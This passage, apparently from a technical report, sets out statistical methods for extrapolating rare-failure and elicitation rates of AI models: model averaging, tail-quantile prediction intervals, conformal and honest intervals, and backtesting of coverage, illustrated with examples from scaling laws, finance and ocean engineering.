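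Stacking keeps a mixture and predicts better once the sample is moderately large, but it can't recover the true distribution either. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the candidates with means 3 and 4 give the right mean, but a variance of 1.24 instead of 1. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, also notes that a weighted sum of candidates can't reproduce a true distribution that arises in some other way.

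In a regression test where each of 15 candidates used only one of the 15 relevant variables, stacking predicted best at nearly every sample size. In a second test, where one candidate had the right form, most methods found it in large samples, but Bayesian model averaging didn't, because of the priors on its parameters. Stacking was unstable in very small samples, and Yao and colleagues found that the leave-one-out scores it relies on were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter, as is the case for many tail forecasts. In all these tests, the new data came from the same distribution as the old, so the results don't measure extrapolation.

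Stacking has begun to replace Bayesian weights in automated modelling for the same reason. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) applies it to statistical models generated from a text description, since all of them may be wrong. The paper also cites a version of stacking in which the weights vary with the input. A developer could use this version to vary the weights with context length, but would then have to extrapolate the weights as well as the curves.

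### Why weights don't carry over

A weight calculated from data inside the fit range mostly reflects how well a curve describes common cases. The Beta and log-normal-type curves for repeated attempts were almost indistinguishable up to 100 attempts, so weights based on those data would stay close to the developer's starting weights. Even when one curve fits the data better, it can forecast worse. Of the four curves for longer prompts, the one that fit best ranked third at forecasting from the shortest prompts.

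Backtest weights are better, but they apply only at the ratio used in the backtest. For example, a straight line might miss a slight bend, while a flexible curve has the right shape but a noisy slope. The line's error grows roughly with the square of the distance on a log scale, and the flexible curve's error grows in proportion to the distance. The table assumes both errors equal 0.3 orders of magnitude at R = 10. The last column gives the weight on the line that minimises the expected squared error of the average.

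| R | Line's error | Flexible curve's error | Best weight on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 10% |

A developer who learned the weights at R = 2 and used them at R = 100 would put 92% of the weight on the worse curve. The average would then miss by about 1.1 orders of magnitude, nearly as much as the line alone.

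*Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) fitted several curves to 19 results from models that make predictions from tables of data. A plain logistic curve didn't fit the two phases of improvement. A power law with a logistic correction had a lower backtest error, but its extrapolation was above a fit to all the model configurations. Weighting the curves by backtest error would favour the corrected power law, but it wouldn't establish which extrapolation is right.

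### Averaging over tail thresholds

The closest precedent for tail forecasts comes from the design of offshore structures. An engineer who fits a generalized Pareto distribution to wave heights has to choose a threshold, and the forecast can change a lot with the choice. Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2015), in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, treat each threshold as a competing model and average over them. With equal prior weights, threshold u_i gets

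w_i = exp(T_i) / Σ_j exp(T_j), with T_i = Σ_r log f(x_r | all data except x_r, threshold u_i).

Here f is the predictive density of the left-out observation x_r. To make the scores comparable, f uses the exact size of an observation only if it is above the highest candidate threshold. Otherwise, f uses only the fact that the observation was not above that threshold. The method then uses these weights to average the forecast distributions of the largest future wave. This has the form of Bayesian model averaging, but with leave-one-out predictions in place of the probability of the data.

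They tested it on 1,000 simulated records of 50 years each, forecasting the median of the highest value in 100 to 10,000 years (R = 2 to 200). The candidate thresholds ran from the 50% to the 90% quantile of the data, and the simulated data came from three distributions:

- With an exponential distribution, every threshold is valid. Averaging had negligible bias and did about as well as the best possible choice, the lowest threshold.
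- With a distribution that follows the generalized Pareto form only above its 75% quantile, averaging gave forecasts that were somewhat too low but less variable than those from the 75% threshold.
- With a normal distribution, no threshold is valid, and long-range forecasts came out too low. The average was more biased than the 90% threshold alone, though much less variable.

For AI forecasts, the most important case is the normal one, where no candidate curve is true. Forecasts from the 50% threshold were substantially too low, yet that threshold received the highest weight slightly more often than any other. Lower thresholds score well because they use more data and predict ordinary exceedances well, and these make up most of the test.

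On real data, averaging only partly protected against implausible forecasts. For 315 storms in the Gulf of Mexico, the 75% threshold alone implied a median 10,000-year wave height of 56.7 metres, while the highest on record anywhere, by the same measure, is 20.6 metres. Averaging reduced the influence of such thresholds, but several with high weights also gave implausible forecasts. Northrop and colleagues removed the worst forecasts by adding oceanographers' information about how heavy the tail could plausibly be.

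A developer could average straight-line forecasts in the same way, across fits that use different numbers of top scores. Schwarzer and Niekum varied that number and found that the choice also matters.

### Results from scaling laws

Averaging curves by quality of fit did not help in a large recent test. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected real training runs and used each method to forecast the rest of a run from its first 20%, so R reached 5. One method fitted a power law, an exponential and a logarithmic curve and averaged them with AIC weights. The table gives each method's skill, which is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast.

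| Method | Loss curves | Reward curves |
|---|---|---|
| Power law alone | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Exponential alone | – | 0.14 |
| AIC-weighted average of three curves | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| FT-PFN | 0.29 | −0.01 |

The average did slightly worse than the power law on losses and worse than the exponential on rewards, although the confidence intervals overlap in both cases and a forecaster would not have known in advance which curve to prefer. The average was also erratic on rewards. Compared with forecasting that the last observed value would persist, its error was 20% lower in one group of 96 runs and 26% higher in another group of 54. In a separate check on reward curves, discarding the earliest part of each run reduced the average's error from 1.37 to 0.80 times that of the last-value forecast, so the early data had evidently been distorting the fits, the weights or both.

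LC-PFN and FT-PFN are neural networks trained on large numbers of synthetic curves, so their forecasts approximate a Bayesian average over a very wide set of shapes. On losses, LC-PFN was far better than the three-curve average, and FT-PFN was worse than it. A wide set of shapes can therefore help, but the benefit depends on which synthetic curves the designers choose and how often each kind appears.

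Equal weights did better in the one case where researchers used them to forecast larger models. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave small models parts of worked solutions and made two forecasts, one from showing the beginning of the solution and one from hiding random words in it. For the Delphi models, beyond ten times the computation used in fitting, the forecasts from hiding words were much too low and those from showing the beginning were much too high. The simple average did well because these errors partly cancelled. But it combined two kinds of measurement under one functional form, so any error in that form would remain. It also beat the ordinary curve partly because it used extra data from the easier tests.

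### When all the curves are wrong in the same way

The main objection to averaging is that it measures only how much the candidate curves differ, and they may all be wrong in the same way. If three curves forecast 0.9 × 10⁻⁴, 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, the between-curve standard deviation is only about 0.05 orders of magnitude. All three forecasts could still be wrong because the fit set lacks a rare kind of prompt, or because of a sudden failure beyond the longest context tested. No choice of weights can fix this, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts.

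One reply is to widen the set of candidates. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a network on synthetic scaling curves with up to three breaks, including curves that fall, rise and fall again. They report better forecasts than earlier methods, especially with few observations. But their training data assume that a curve falling at the last observation never breaks later, and that a rising one always falls eventually. Lee and colleagues excluded later breaks in falling curves because allowing them would make the forecasts too uncertain to be useful. These assumptions suit the errors of models in training, but there is no reason to expect a failure rate that rises with context length to fall again.

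Another reply is to drop the weights and report the worst case over a class of tails. In the first section's worked example, the straight line gave a probability of 0.13 for the worst query in 100,000. If the threshold stays at one query in 1,000 and the scale stays the same, but the shape parameter can take any value from −0.2 to 0.2, the forecast ranges from 0.07 to 0.30. For one query in a billion, it ranges from 0.13 to nearly 1. These ranges still depend on the limits chosen for the class.

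The developer can also report each curve separately, with its assumptions. Separate curves are less convenient than one number, but they show what further testing could resolve. Suppose the developer in the worked example runs 10,000 queries under the conditions being forecast, and none fails. The probability of that result is about 0.005% under curve A, 37% under curve B and 99% under curve C. By Bayes' rule, the weights change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to almost 0, 0.36 and 0.64, and the average failure probability drops from 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ to about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Ten failures would instead move nearly all the weight to curve A.

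## Prediction intervals that widen with distance

To judge how large a forecast's error might be, whether the forecast comes from one curve or an average of several, the developer needs a prediction interval, a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability, such as 95%. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the slope of a line or the tail quantile Q(n). It is narrower than a prediction interval because it leaves out the chance variation in the observation itself.

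Suppose a tester measures failure rates at six context lengths, doubling from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The tester fits a straight line to the log-odds of failure against the logarithm of length, and forecasts a rate of 10% at about a million tokens. If the measured log-odds scatter around the line with standard deviation s, the variance of a new measurement around the forecast is

s² × [1 + 1/m + (x − x̄)²/S].

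Here m is the number of lengths tested, x is the logarithm of the length being forecast, x̄ is the average logarithm in the fit set, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the fit set's logarithms from x̄. Dropping the 1 gives the variance for the line alone. With s = 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the line at a million tokens is 3.4% to 26%, and the prediction interval for a measured rate is 2.6% to 31%. The last term in the brackets accounts for about 60% of the prediction variance at a million tokens and 23% at 128,000.

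A prediction interval for a tail forecast has to allow for four things:

- error in the fitted parameters, because another fit set would have given a different line;
- randomness in the outcome, because the worst of N queries depends on which queries arrive;
- measurement noise in the scores, if the tester estimates elicitation probabilities by sampling answers;
- doubt about the curve, which the between-curve variance measures in part.

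Measurement noise biases the top of the fit set upwards, because the queries with the highest measured scores are partly those whose sampled answers happened to look worst. If the noise has standard deviation s at every score and the tail is exponential with scale σ, the line moves up by s²/(2σ) and its slope stays the same. In the first section's worked example, 1,000 answers to a query with an elicitation probability of 0.01 give a score whose noise has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which moves the line up by only 0.013. With 100 answers, the noise would be about three times as large and the shift ten times as large. About 37% of queries with that elicitation probability would also show no failures in 100 answers, and so have no finite score.

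### The log R rule

For a straight tail, the forecast is

Q(n) = u + σ × log(n/n₀),

where one input in n₀ scores above u. If the forecaster knows u but has estimated σ, an error in σ is multiplied by log(n/n₀). When n₀ is the size of the fit set, n/n₀ is the extrapolation ratio R, so

standard error of the forecast = standard error of σ × log R.

Every tenfold increase in R therefore widens the interval by the same amount on the score scale. In the worked example, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by 2/3, which adds 0.405 to the score. Suppose the standard error of this slope is one third of the slope, or 0.135, and there is no other error.

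| R | One query in | Forecast | 95% range | Width in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.30 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.54 | 1.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.67 | 0.14 to 0.92 | 3.18 |

A standard error of about one third of σ is realistic for the estimate of σ. If the tail is exactly exponential and the forecaster uses the k highest scores efficiently, the standard error is σ/√k, which gives that figure for nine or ten scores. Halving it would take about 40 scores, and the added scores would come from more ordinary queries.

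Having no other error is less realistic. A forecaster who fits the ten highest of 1,000 scores knows neither the slope nor the exact level that one query in 100 exceeds, and the extrapolation starts from that level. The distance then becomes log(kR), and the standard error is

(σ/√k) × √(1 + log²(kR)).

At R = 100, this widens the confidence interval for Q(100,000) from 0.03–0.30 to about 0.01–0.38. A prediction interval for the actual worst of 100,000 queries also has to account for chance in which queries are drawn, and this raises the upper end to about 0.48.

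The same rule applies to scaling laws. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* illustrates it with simulated training runs, where error in the fitted exponent adds uncertainty to the forecast of log excess loss in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the data. Excess loss is the loss above a floor that remains at any scale, and the illustration treats this floor as known. If the forecaster has to estimate the floor, the error in that estimate is correlated with the errors in the other parameters. Very far from the data, little excess loss remains, so most of the uncertainty in the total loss comes from uncertainty in the floor.

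### Heavy tails and unknown shapes

For a heavy-tailed score, such as the cost of an error in money, the usual forecast is Weissman's estimator from 1978:

Q(n) ≈ Q(n₀) × (n/n₀)^γ.

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line with slope γ, so the same reasoning applies to log Q(n). Peng and Qi (2006), in *Confidence regions for high quantiles of a heavy tailed distribution*, give an interval that, in the notation used here, is

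log Q(n) ± z × γ × log(kR)/√k,

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The k highest scores supply the estimate of γ. With k = 100 and γ = 0.2, the interval extends a factor of 1.4 either side of the forecast at R = 100 and a factor of 2.1 at R = 1,000,000. With γ = 0.5, these factors are 2.5 and 6.1.

Peng and Qi derive the interval for cases where log(kR)/√k is close to zero and the bias from the tail's imperfect fit is negligible. The first condition is hard to meet. For example, log(kR)/√k is 0.92 when k = 100 and R = 100, and 5.1 when k = 10 and R = 1,000,000. They conclude that even when both conditions hold, the interval's coverage approaches the stated level only slowly.

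Weissman's estimator assumes that the tail is heavy. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the tail is heavy, exponential or bounded has to estimate σ and γ together with the generalized Pareto distribution, and the interval then widens much faster. If the true γ is zero and L = log(kR), the usual large-sample formulas give a standard error of

(σL/√k) × √(1 + (L/2 − 1)²),

leaving out the error in the threshold. The first factor is the error of a straight line. The second is the price of not knowing the shape. With k = 100, the interval is 3.7 times as wide as the straight line's at R = 100 and 8.3 times as wide at R = 1,000,000. For large L, the width grows with the square of the logarithm of distance. A forecaster who fixes γ at zero gets a much narrower interval, but only by assuming away the main source of doubt.

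### When there are only a few tail points

The ± formulas treat the estimated slope as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for ten scores. If the tail is exponential, the estimate of σ is the average amount by which the ten highest scores exceed the eleventh, and the exact 95% interval for σ runs from 0.59 to 2.09 times this estimate. The normal approximation gives 0.38 to 1.62 times the estimate.

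In the worked example, replacing the symmetric interval with the exact one changes the range from 0.03–0.30 to 0.06–0.43 at R = 100, and from 0.14–0.92 to 0.33–0.97 at R = 1,000,000. The symmetric interval was too low at both ends. The error at the upper end is more serious, because at R = 100 a developer would plan for a worst case of 0.30 when the data can't rule out 0.43.

Müller and Wang (2017), in *Fixed-k Asymptotic Inference About Tail Properties*, extend this approach to tails of unknown shape. Earlier methods assume that the number of tail observations grows without limit as the sample grows, which lets them estimate γ precisely. Müller and Wang keep k fixed and need extreme value theory to hold only for the k largest observations. Once these observations are shifted and rescaled, their joint distribution depends only on γ. The forecaster can therefore calculate how often an interval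 would contain Q(n) for each possible γ, and choose one that would contain it at least 95% of the time for every γ in a stated range.

In simulations for *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data* (2020), fixed-k intervals kept their stated coverage for the 99.9% quantile, while likelihood intervals fell well short of theirs when k was below 250. *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity* (2022) also combines a fixed number of top values into a statistic that the forecaster can calculate without knowing γ.

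*Fixed-k Inference for Conditional Extremal Quantiles* (2019) adapts the method to tails that vary with a condition, using the k tail observations whose conditions are nearest to the one of interest. This suits a context length between two tested lengths. Beyond the longest tested length, the nearest observations all come from around that length, so the interval would describe the tail at that length and would not widen with distance.

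### The width depends on the scale

For repeated attempts, Feng and colleagues put both ends of the confidence interval for α, which sets how fast the unsolved share U(n) falls, into their forecast formula:

success rate after N attempts = 1 − U(n) × (n/N)^(α ± 1.96 × SE).

Suppose 70% of prompts have produced the behaviour after 100 attempts, and the estimate of α is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05. The interval for α is then 0.302 to 0.498.

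| Attempts | Forecast | 95% interval | Width in percentage points | Highest unsolved share divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.1% | 85.0–90.5% | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 95.2% | 92.5–97.0% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.2% | 98.1–99.7% | 1.6 | 6.1 |

The interval narrows in percentage points because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but it widens in the logarithm of the unsolved share, where the error in α is multiplied by log(N/n). Calling an interval narrow therefore means little without giving its scale. A developer who wants to know how many of 1,000 prompts would resist a million attempts gets an imprecise forecast of 3 to 19.

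This interval includes only the error in α, because it treats the success rate after 100 attempts as known. If the fit set contains 159 prompts, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments, and the forecast is for new prompts of the same kind, that 70% rate has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Including this error, and treating it as independent of the error in α, widens the interval at 1,000 attempts to about 83–91%. It hardly changes the interval at a million attempts, where the error in α is four times as large on the log scale as at 1,000 and dominates. These are confidence intervals for the average over all such prompts. A prediction interval for the measured rate on another 159 prompts would be wider, about 82–94% at 1,000 attempts.

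More prompts, or more attempts per prompt, would narrow these intervals. Feng and colleagues show that the variance of the estimate of α is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so halving its standard error takes four times as many prompts. Further attempts help less once each prompt has had many.

These prediction intervals assume that the curve has the right shape. If 3% of prompts can never produce the behaviour, the success rate can't exceed 97%, and the whole interval at a million attempts lies above the true rate.

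### Likelihood, Bayesian and bootstrap intervals

A forecaster can build an interval in several ways, and each covers a different part of the error.

| Method | Error in the parameters | Randomness in the outcome | Wrong curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile likelihood | yes | no | no |
| Bayesian predictive distribution | yes | yes | only among the candidates averaged |
| Bootstrap of the fit | yes | only if simulated separately | no |
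| Conformal interval from backtests | as far as past errors reflect it | as far as past errors reflect it | as far as past errors reflect it |

For a profile likelihood interval, the forecaster tries many values of Q(n), adjusting the other parameters each time to fit the data as well as possible, and keeps the values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. The interval can be asymmetric, which matters in the tail. In a rainfall example from *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020), based on 142 days above a threshold, the estimate was 148 mm and the 95% interval was 109 to 247 mm. A symmetric interval of the same width would have stopped at 217 mm. A correction for small samples shifted the interval upward, to 120 to 261 mm.

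The forecaster in that example still had to choose the threshold and the family of tail distributions. Peng and Qi's own likelihood interval accounts for the threshold being a random observation, but not for the choice of how many scores to use. They preferred a third method, data tilting, which reweights the observations as little as possible to make the fitted quantile equal a candidate value, and rejects candidates that need too much reweighting. In their simulations, it was less sensitive to the number of scores used.

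A Bayesian predictive distribution averages the distribution of the outcome over all plausible parameter values. For an exponential tail estimated from k scores, with the standard uninformative prior for σ, the calculation has a simple result. The chance that the next input exceeds the threshold u by more than x, given that it exceeds u at all, is

(1 + x/(kσ̂))^(−k),

where σ̂ is the estimate of σ. This is a generalized Pareto tail with shape parameter 1/k. Uncertainty about the slope of an exponential tail therefore makes the predictive tail heavy. With ten scores and a known threshold at one query in 1,000, the elicitation probability that the next query has a one-in-100,000 chance of exceeding is 0.19, compared with 0.13 on the fitted line. At one in a billion, it is 0.98 instead of 0.67. The prior matters too, especially when k is small.

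Forecasts for new models must also account for variation between developers, because their models don't all follow the same curve. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes each model's abilities as the sum of a term for its family and a term for features such as size and training data. The family terms follow a normal distribution, and a benchmark score varies around its expected value μ with variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where a larger φ means less noise. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 99, the score's standard deviation is 5 percentage points, even if every other parameter is known exactly.

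Cai and colleagues use this model to build prediction intervals for unevaluated AI models. Results from earlier members of a family narrow the interval for its next member. For a new family, the interval has to include the full variation between families. They say their theory measures uncertainty under the fitted model, and that they don't regard the families they studied as a random sample of all possible families. A family with a new kind of safety training could therefore fall outside the intervals.

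The bootstrap refits the curve to many resamples of the fit set and measures how much the forecast varies. Bryant and Liu warn against using this spread as a prediction interval. The spread shows how much the fit varies, not how much new observations vary around it, so it shrinks as the fit set grows even when the curve is wrong. The standard scaling law, for example, was wrong for their small image classifiers. Resampling causes another problem in the tail, because a resample can't contain a score higher than the highest in the fit set, and about 37% of resamples leave that score out. Simulating new scores from the fitted curve avoids this problem but assumes that the curve is right.

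### Conformal intervals from nested extrapolations

Conformal prediction uses the errors of past forecasts to set the width of the next interval. It doesn't require the curve to be true. It does require the new error to be exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that the new error is no more likely than any other to be the largest. Errors from a random split would not meet this condition for a forecast beyond the data, so Bryant and Liu collect errors from extrapolations instead:

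1. Sort the training runs along the variable to be extrapolated, such as computation.
2. Fit the curve to the lowest 40% of runs.
3. Forecast every run above the cut, and record each error as the difference between the logarithms of forecast and outcome.
4. Move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, until it passes 85%.
5. For a 90% interval, find the limits that leave out 5% of the errors at each end, and apply them to the new forecast.

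The limits are factors that multiply the forecast, and they need not be symmetric. If past forecasts were mostly too low, more of the interval lies above the new forecast. If the curve is misspecified, the past errors are large and the interval is therefore wide. None of the other methods can widen the interval for this reason using a single curve.

Bryant and Liu pool the errors from all distances, so the interval has the same relative width for near and far forecasts. With 100 runs, the procedure records about 375 errors from ten fits. About half of them come from the 20 runs immediately above a cut, and only 13% come from runs more than 40 places above it. The pooled interval will therefore usually be too narrow for the longest forecasts. The 375 errors also involve only 60 different runs, so they are far from independent.

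One remedy is to divide each past error by the logarithm of its extrapolation ratio before finding the limits, then multiply the limits by log R for the new forecast. If the upper limit is 0.1 orders of magnitude per doubling, the forecast gets a margin of 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2) at R = 8 and 0.6 (a factor of 4) at R = 64. This restores the log R rule but assumes that errors grow in proportion to log R, and a slight bend in the true curve makes them grow faster.

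The number of past errors also limits how high an interval's stated probability can be. A 90% interval that leaves out 5% at each end needs at least 19 errors. The earlier backtest over six context lengths gave only six. If those were exchangeable with the next error, the next error would not exceed the largest of them with a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. A one-sided 99.9% limit needs 999 errors. Engelke and colleagues explain that very high probabilities require extrapolation beyond the recorded errors. They describe a method that fits a generalized Pareto tail to the errors, which makes higher probabilities possible under certain assumptions. The developer then depends on a second tail forecast to measure the uncertainty of the first.

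### Honest intervals

Statisticians call a 95% interval honest if it contains the true value at least 95% of the time for every distribution in a stated class. Ordinary intervals usually guarantee only that coverage approaches 95% for each distribution as the sample grows, and some distributions need far larger samples than others. For a fit set of any given size, coverage could therefore be much lower than 95% for some of the tails that the forecaster considers possible.

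To make an interval honest, the forecaster has to widen it to allow for the largest bias any tail in the class could cause. In the worked example, suppose the shape parameter could be anywhere in a stated range, and the slope at one query in 1,000 still has a standard error of one third. A simple honest interval covers the ordinary 95% intervals for every shape in the range.

| Shape parameters in the class | Range at R = 100 | Range at R = 1,000,000 |
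|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 0.03 to 0.30 | 0.14 to 0.92 |
| −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.36 | 0.08 to 0.99 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.60 | 0.03 to nearly 1 |

At R = 100, allowing for a slight curve in the tail widens the interval only a little, but at R = 1,000,000, the widest class allows almost every probability. The forecaster can't avoid this widening by using the data to pick a narrower class, because two tails can produce nearly identical fit sets and then diverge further out. An interval that is honest for both tails has to include both values of Q(n), so it must be longer than it would be if the forecaster knew the tail was straight.

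Without any restriction on the tail, an honest interval is useless. Suppose that slightly more than one query in 100,000 always produces the behaviour, so that Q(100,000) corresponds to a probability of 1. A fit set of 1,000 queries has about a 99% chance of containing none of these queries, in which case it looks like a fit set from a model without this problem. The upper end of an honest 95% interval must therefore be 1 for nearly every fit set, however safe the scores look.

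An interval is therefore honest only relative to a class, and the forecast has to state that class. Müller and Wang's intervals are honest over a range of shape parameters, provided that extreme value theory describes the top k scores. They don't account for a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the fit set. The range that Singh and Singh calculated for repeated attempts, from almost zero to 42% unsolved, is honest over a much broader class because it assumes no particular distribution of elicitation probabilities.

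A developer who wants a shorter honest interval needs evidence from outside the fit set that supports a smaller class. Because high quantiles are sensitive to the shape parameter, Davison and colleagues recommend pooling information about it where possible. If 25 behaviours had the same shape parameter and gave independent estimates of it, the pooled standard error would be a fifth of the standard error for one behaviour. But the shared shape parameter would then be one of the assumptions that define the class.

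## Checking whether the intervals cover the outcomes

A developer can check how often earlier intervals of the same kind contained the outcome, even though it can't confirm that an interval is based on the right class of tails. In each backtest, the developer builds an interval from the fit set alone and records whether the held-out outcome falls inside it. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. If the method is sound, about 95 of every 100 independent 95% intervals will contain their outcomes. For the worst of N queries, the interval has to be a prediction interval, because a narrow confidence interval for Q(N) would miss most outcomes even if it contained the true Q(N).

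### Each ratio and each side separately

The table gives invented results for 200 independent backtests of 95% intervals.

| R | Tests | Outcomes above the interval | Outcomes below | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 1 | 2 | 97.5% |
| 10 | 60 | 3 | 1 | 93.3% |
| 100 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 70.0% |
| All | 200 | 10 | 3 | 93.5% |

The overall figure looks acceptable, since correct 95% intervals would do this badly or worse about one time in five. At R = 100, however, six of the 20 outcomes fell outside their intervals, and correct intervals would miss six or more in only about one of every 3,000 sets of 20. The overall figure barely reflects the long forecasts because there are far more short ones.

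In all six of those misses, the risk was higher than the interval's upper limit. A 95% interval normally leaves out 2.5% of outcomes on each side. If 5% of outcomes exceed the upper limit and none fall below the lower one, coverage is still 95%, but the upper limit is too low twice as often as intended. Anyone who plans around the upper limit therefore needs to know how often outcomes exceed it, as well as the overall coverage.

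### The binomial test

The standard test of coverage comes from banking. A bank's value-at-risk is the loss that it expects to exceed on only a small fraction of days, often 1%, and regulators check how often the actual loss is larger. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that compares the two rates. If the stated miss rate is α, and x of T forecasts miss, the observed rate is α̂ = x/T and the test statistic is

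2 log [((1 − α̂)/(1 − α))^(T−x) × (α̂/α)^x].

This is zero when the observed rate equals the stated one and grows as they move apart. With many tests, an accurate model gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. With few tests, it is safer to add up the exact binomial probabilities,

P(x misses) = C(T, x) × α^x × (1 − α)^(T−x).

Suppose a developer runs 20 independent backtests of 95% intervals and sees two misses. Two or fewer misses occur 92% of the time if the true coverage is 95%, but they also occur 40% of the time if it is 85%. The 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from about 68% to 99%, so this result is weak evidence about whether the intervals achieve 95% coverage.

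The next table uses the lowest cutoff that rejects correct 95% intervals at most 5% of the time.

| Independent tests | Reject at | Chance of rejection if coverage is 95% | If coverage is 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more misses | 1.6% | 35% |
| 50 | 6 or more | 3.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 10 or more | 2.8% | 94% |

Checking stricter limits takes far more tests. To show with 95% confidence that outcomes exceed an upper limit less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 independent tests with no outcome above the limit.

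Banks have the same difficulty even with daily data. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) cites Kupiec's calculation for a bank whose losses exceed its reported limit on 3% of days instead of the required 1%. A test on one year of data detects this only 65% of the time, and a test on two years about 90%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which supervisors use to judge banks' risk models, gives error rates for tests on 250 days of data. If supervisors reject models with five or more misses, they wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models and wrongly accept 12.8% of those with a true miss rate of 3%. Raising the cutoff to seven changes these figures to 1.4% and 37.5%. The Committee therefore uses three zones. Up to four misses raise little concern, five to nine lead the supervisor to ask for more information, and ten or more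 count as strong evidence against the model. A developer with 20 backtests could reasonably report an inconclusive result in a similar way.

### Overlapping splits

The binomial test assumes that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, criticised earlier work for checking only the overall miss rate. Campbell gives the example of a bank whose losses should exceed a limit on 5% of days, but exceed it on 20% of the days that follow a miss and 4.2% of other days. The overall rate is still 5%, so the count of misses gives little sign of the problem. With a year of data, a test that compares the two rates detects it 56% of the time.

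In backtests of AI forecasts, misses cluster mainly because the tests share data. Schwarzer and Niekum, for example, split the same 2,300 prompts at random 200 times, holding out 2,050 each time. A random split of this size holds out the riskiest prompt 89% of the time. If a tester used these splits to check intervals for the worst held-out prompt, about 178 of the 200 tests would use the same outcome. If that prompt were unusually risky, the intervals could miss in most of the tests.

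If the misses in any two tests have correlation ρ, then n tests give only as precise an estimate of coverage as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 200 splits are worth fewer than ten independent tests, and no number of further splits can raise this above ten. A simple safeguard is to calculate coverage separately for each pool of data, and to judge the uncertainty from how much the pools differ.

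### Why width has to count

Useless intervals can have high coverage. A range from 0 to 1 contains every possible failure probability. A forecaster could reach exactly 95% coverage by giving that range for 19 out of 20 forecasts and a range narrow enough to miss the true value for the twentieth.

Accounting for the size of each miss doesn't solve this. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) scored simulated value-at-risk limits with a penalty of 1 plus the squared size of the miss whenever a loss exceeded the limit. One model assumed too heavy a tail, so its limits were too cautious. The correct model didn't score better than this one in any of 1,000 simulations, because the score doesn't penalize limits for being too cautious.

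An interval score adds a charge for width. For an interval from l to u that should miss with probability α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the interval),

where the distance is zero if the outcome is inside. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, missing by one unit costs as much as 40 units of width. The table compares three invented forecasters over 20 tests, with widths and misses in orders of magnitude.

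| Width of the intervals | Misses | Size of each miss | Coverage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.3 | 80% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 95% | 2.4 |
| 12 | 0 | – | 100% | 12.0 |

The middle forecaster has the best score, although the third has higher coverage. But if the middle forecaster's only miss had been 1.0 instead of 0.2, its score would have been 4.0, worse than the first forecaster's. With 20 tests, a single outcome can change the ranking.

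A developer who cares only about the upper limit can use the pinball loss, which scores one quantile at a time. For a limit that outcomes should exceed 2.5% of the time, the loss is 0.975 times the distance between the outcome and the limit when the outcome is above the limit, and 0.025 times that distance when it is below. A limit that is too low by some amount therefore gets 39 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. Adding the pinball losses for the two ends of an interval gives the interval score multiplied by α/2.

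These scores depend only on the limits they assess. Two forecasts with the same 95% interval get the same interval score, even if one puts the 99.9% limit a hundred times higher. Scoring the whole forecast distribution doesn't fully solve this problem. Under a proper scoring rule, no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, but for any such rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible one. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) discusses this limitation and proves that using several proper scoring rules together doesn't avoid it.

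### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly. Let G(t) be the probability that a forecast gives to an outcome above a threshold t. Forecasts are tail calibrated if two conditions hold ever more closely as t rises:

- Frequency: the share of outcomes above t matches the average of G(t) over the forecasts.
- Severity: for the outcomes y that do exceed t, the values z = 1 − G(y)/G(t) are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

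Suppose 1,000 forecasts each give a 2% chance of exceeding t. About 20 outcomes should exceed it, and about two of those should have z above 0.9. If 20 exceed it but 10 of them have z above 0.9, the forecasts get the frequency right but underestimate how large the exceedances are.

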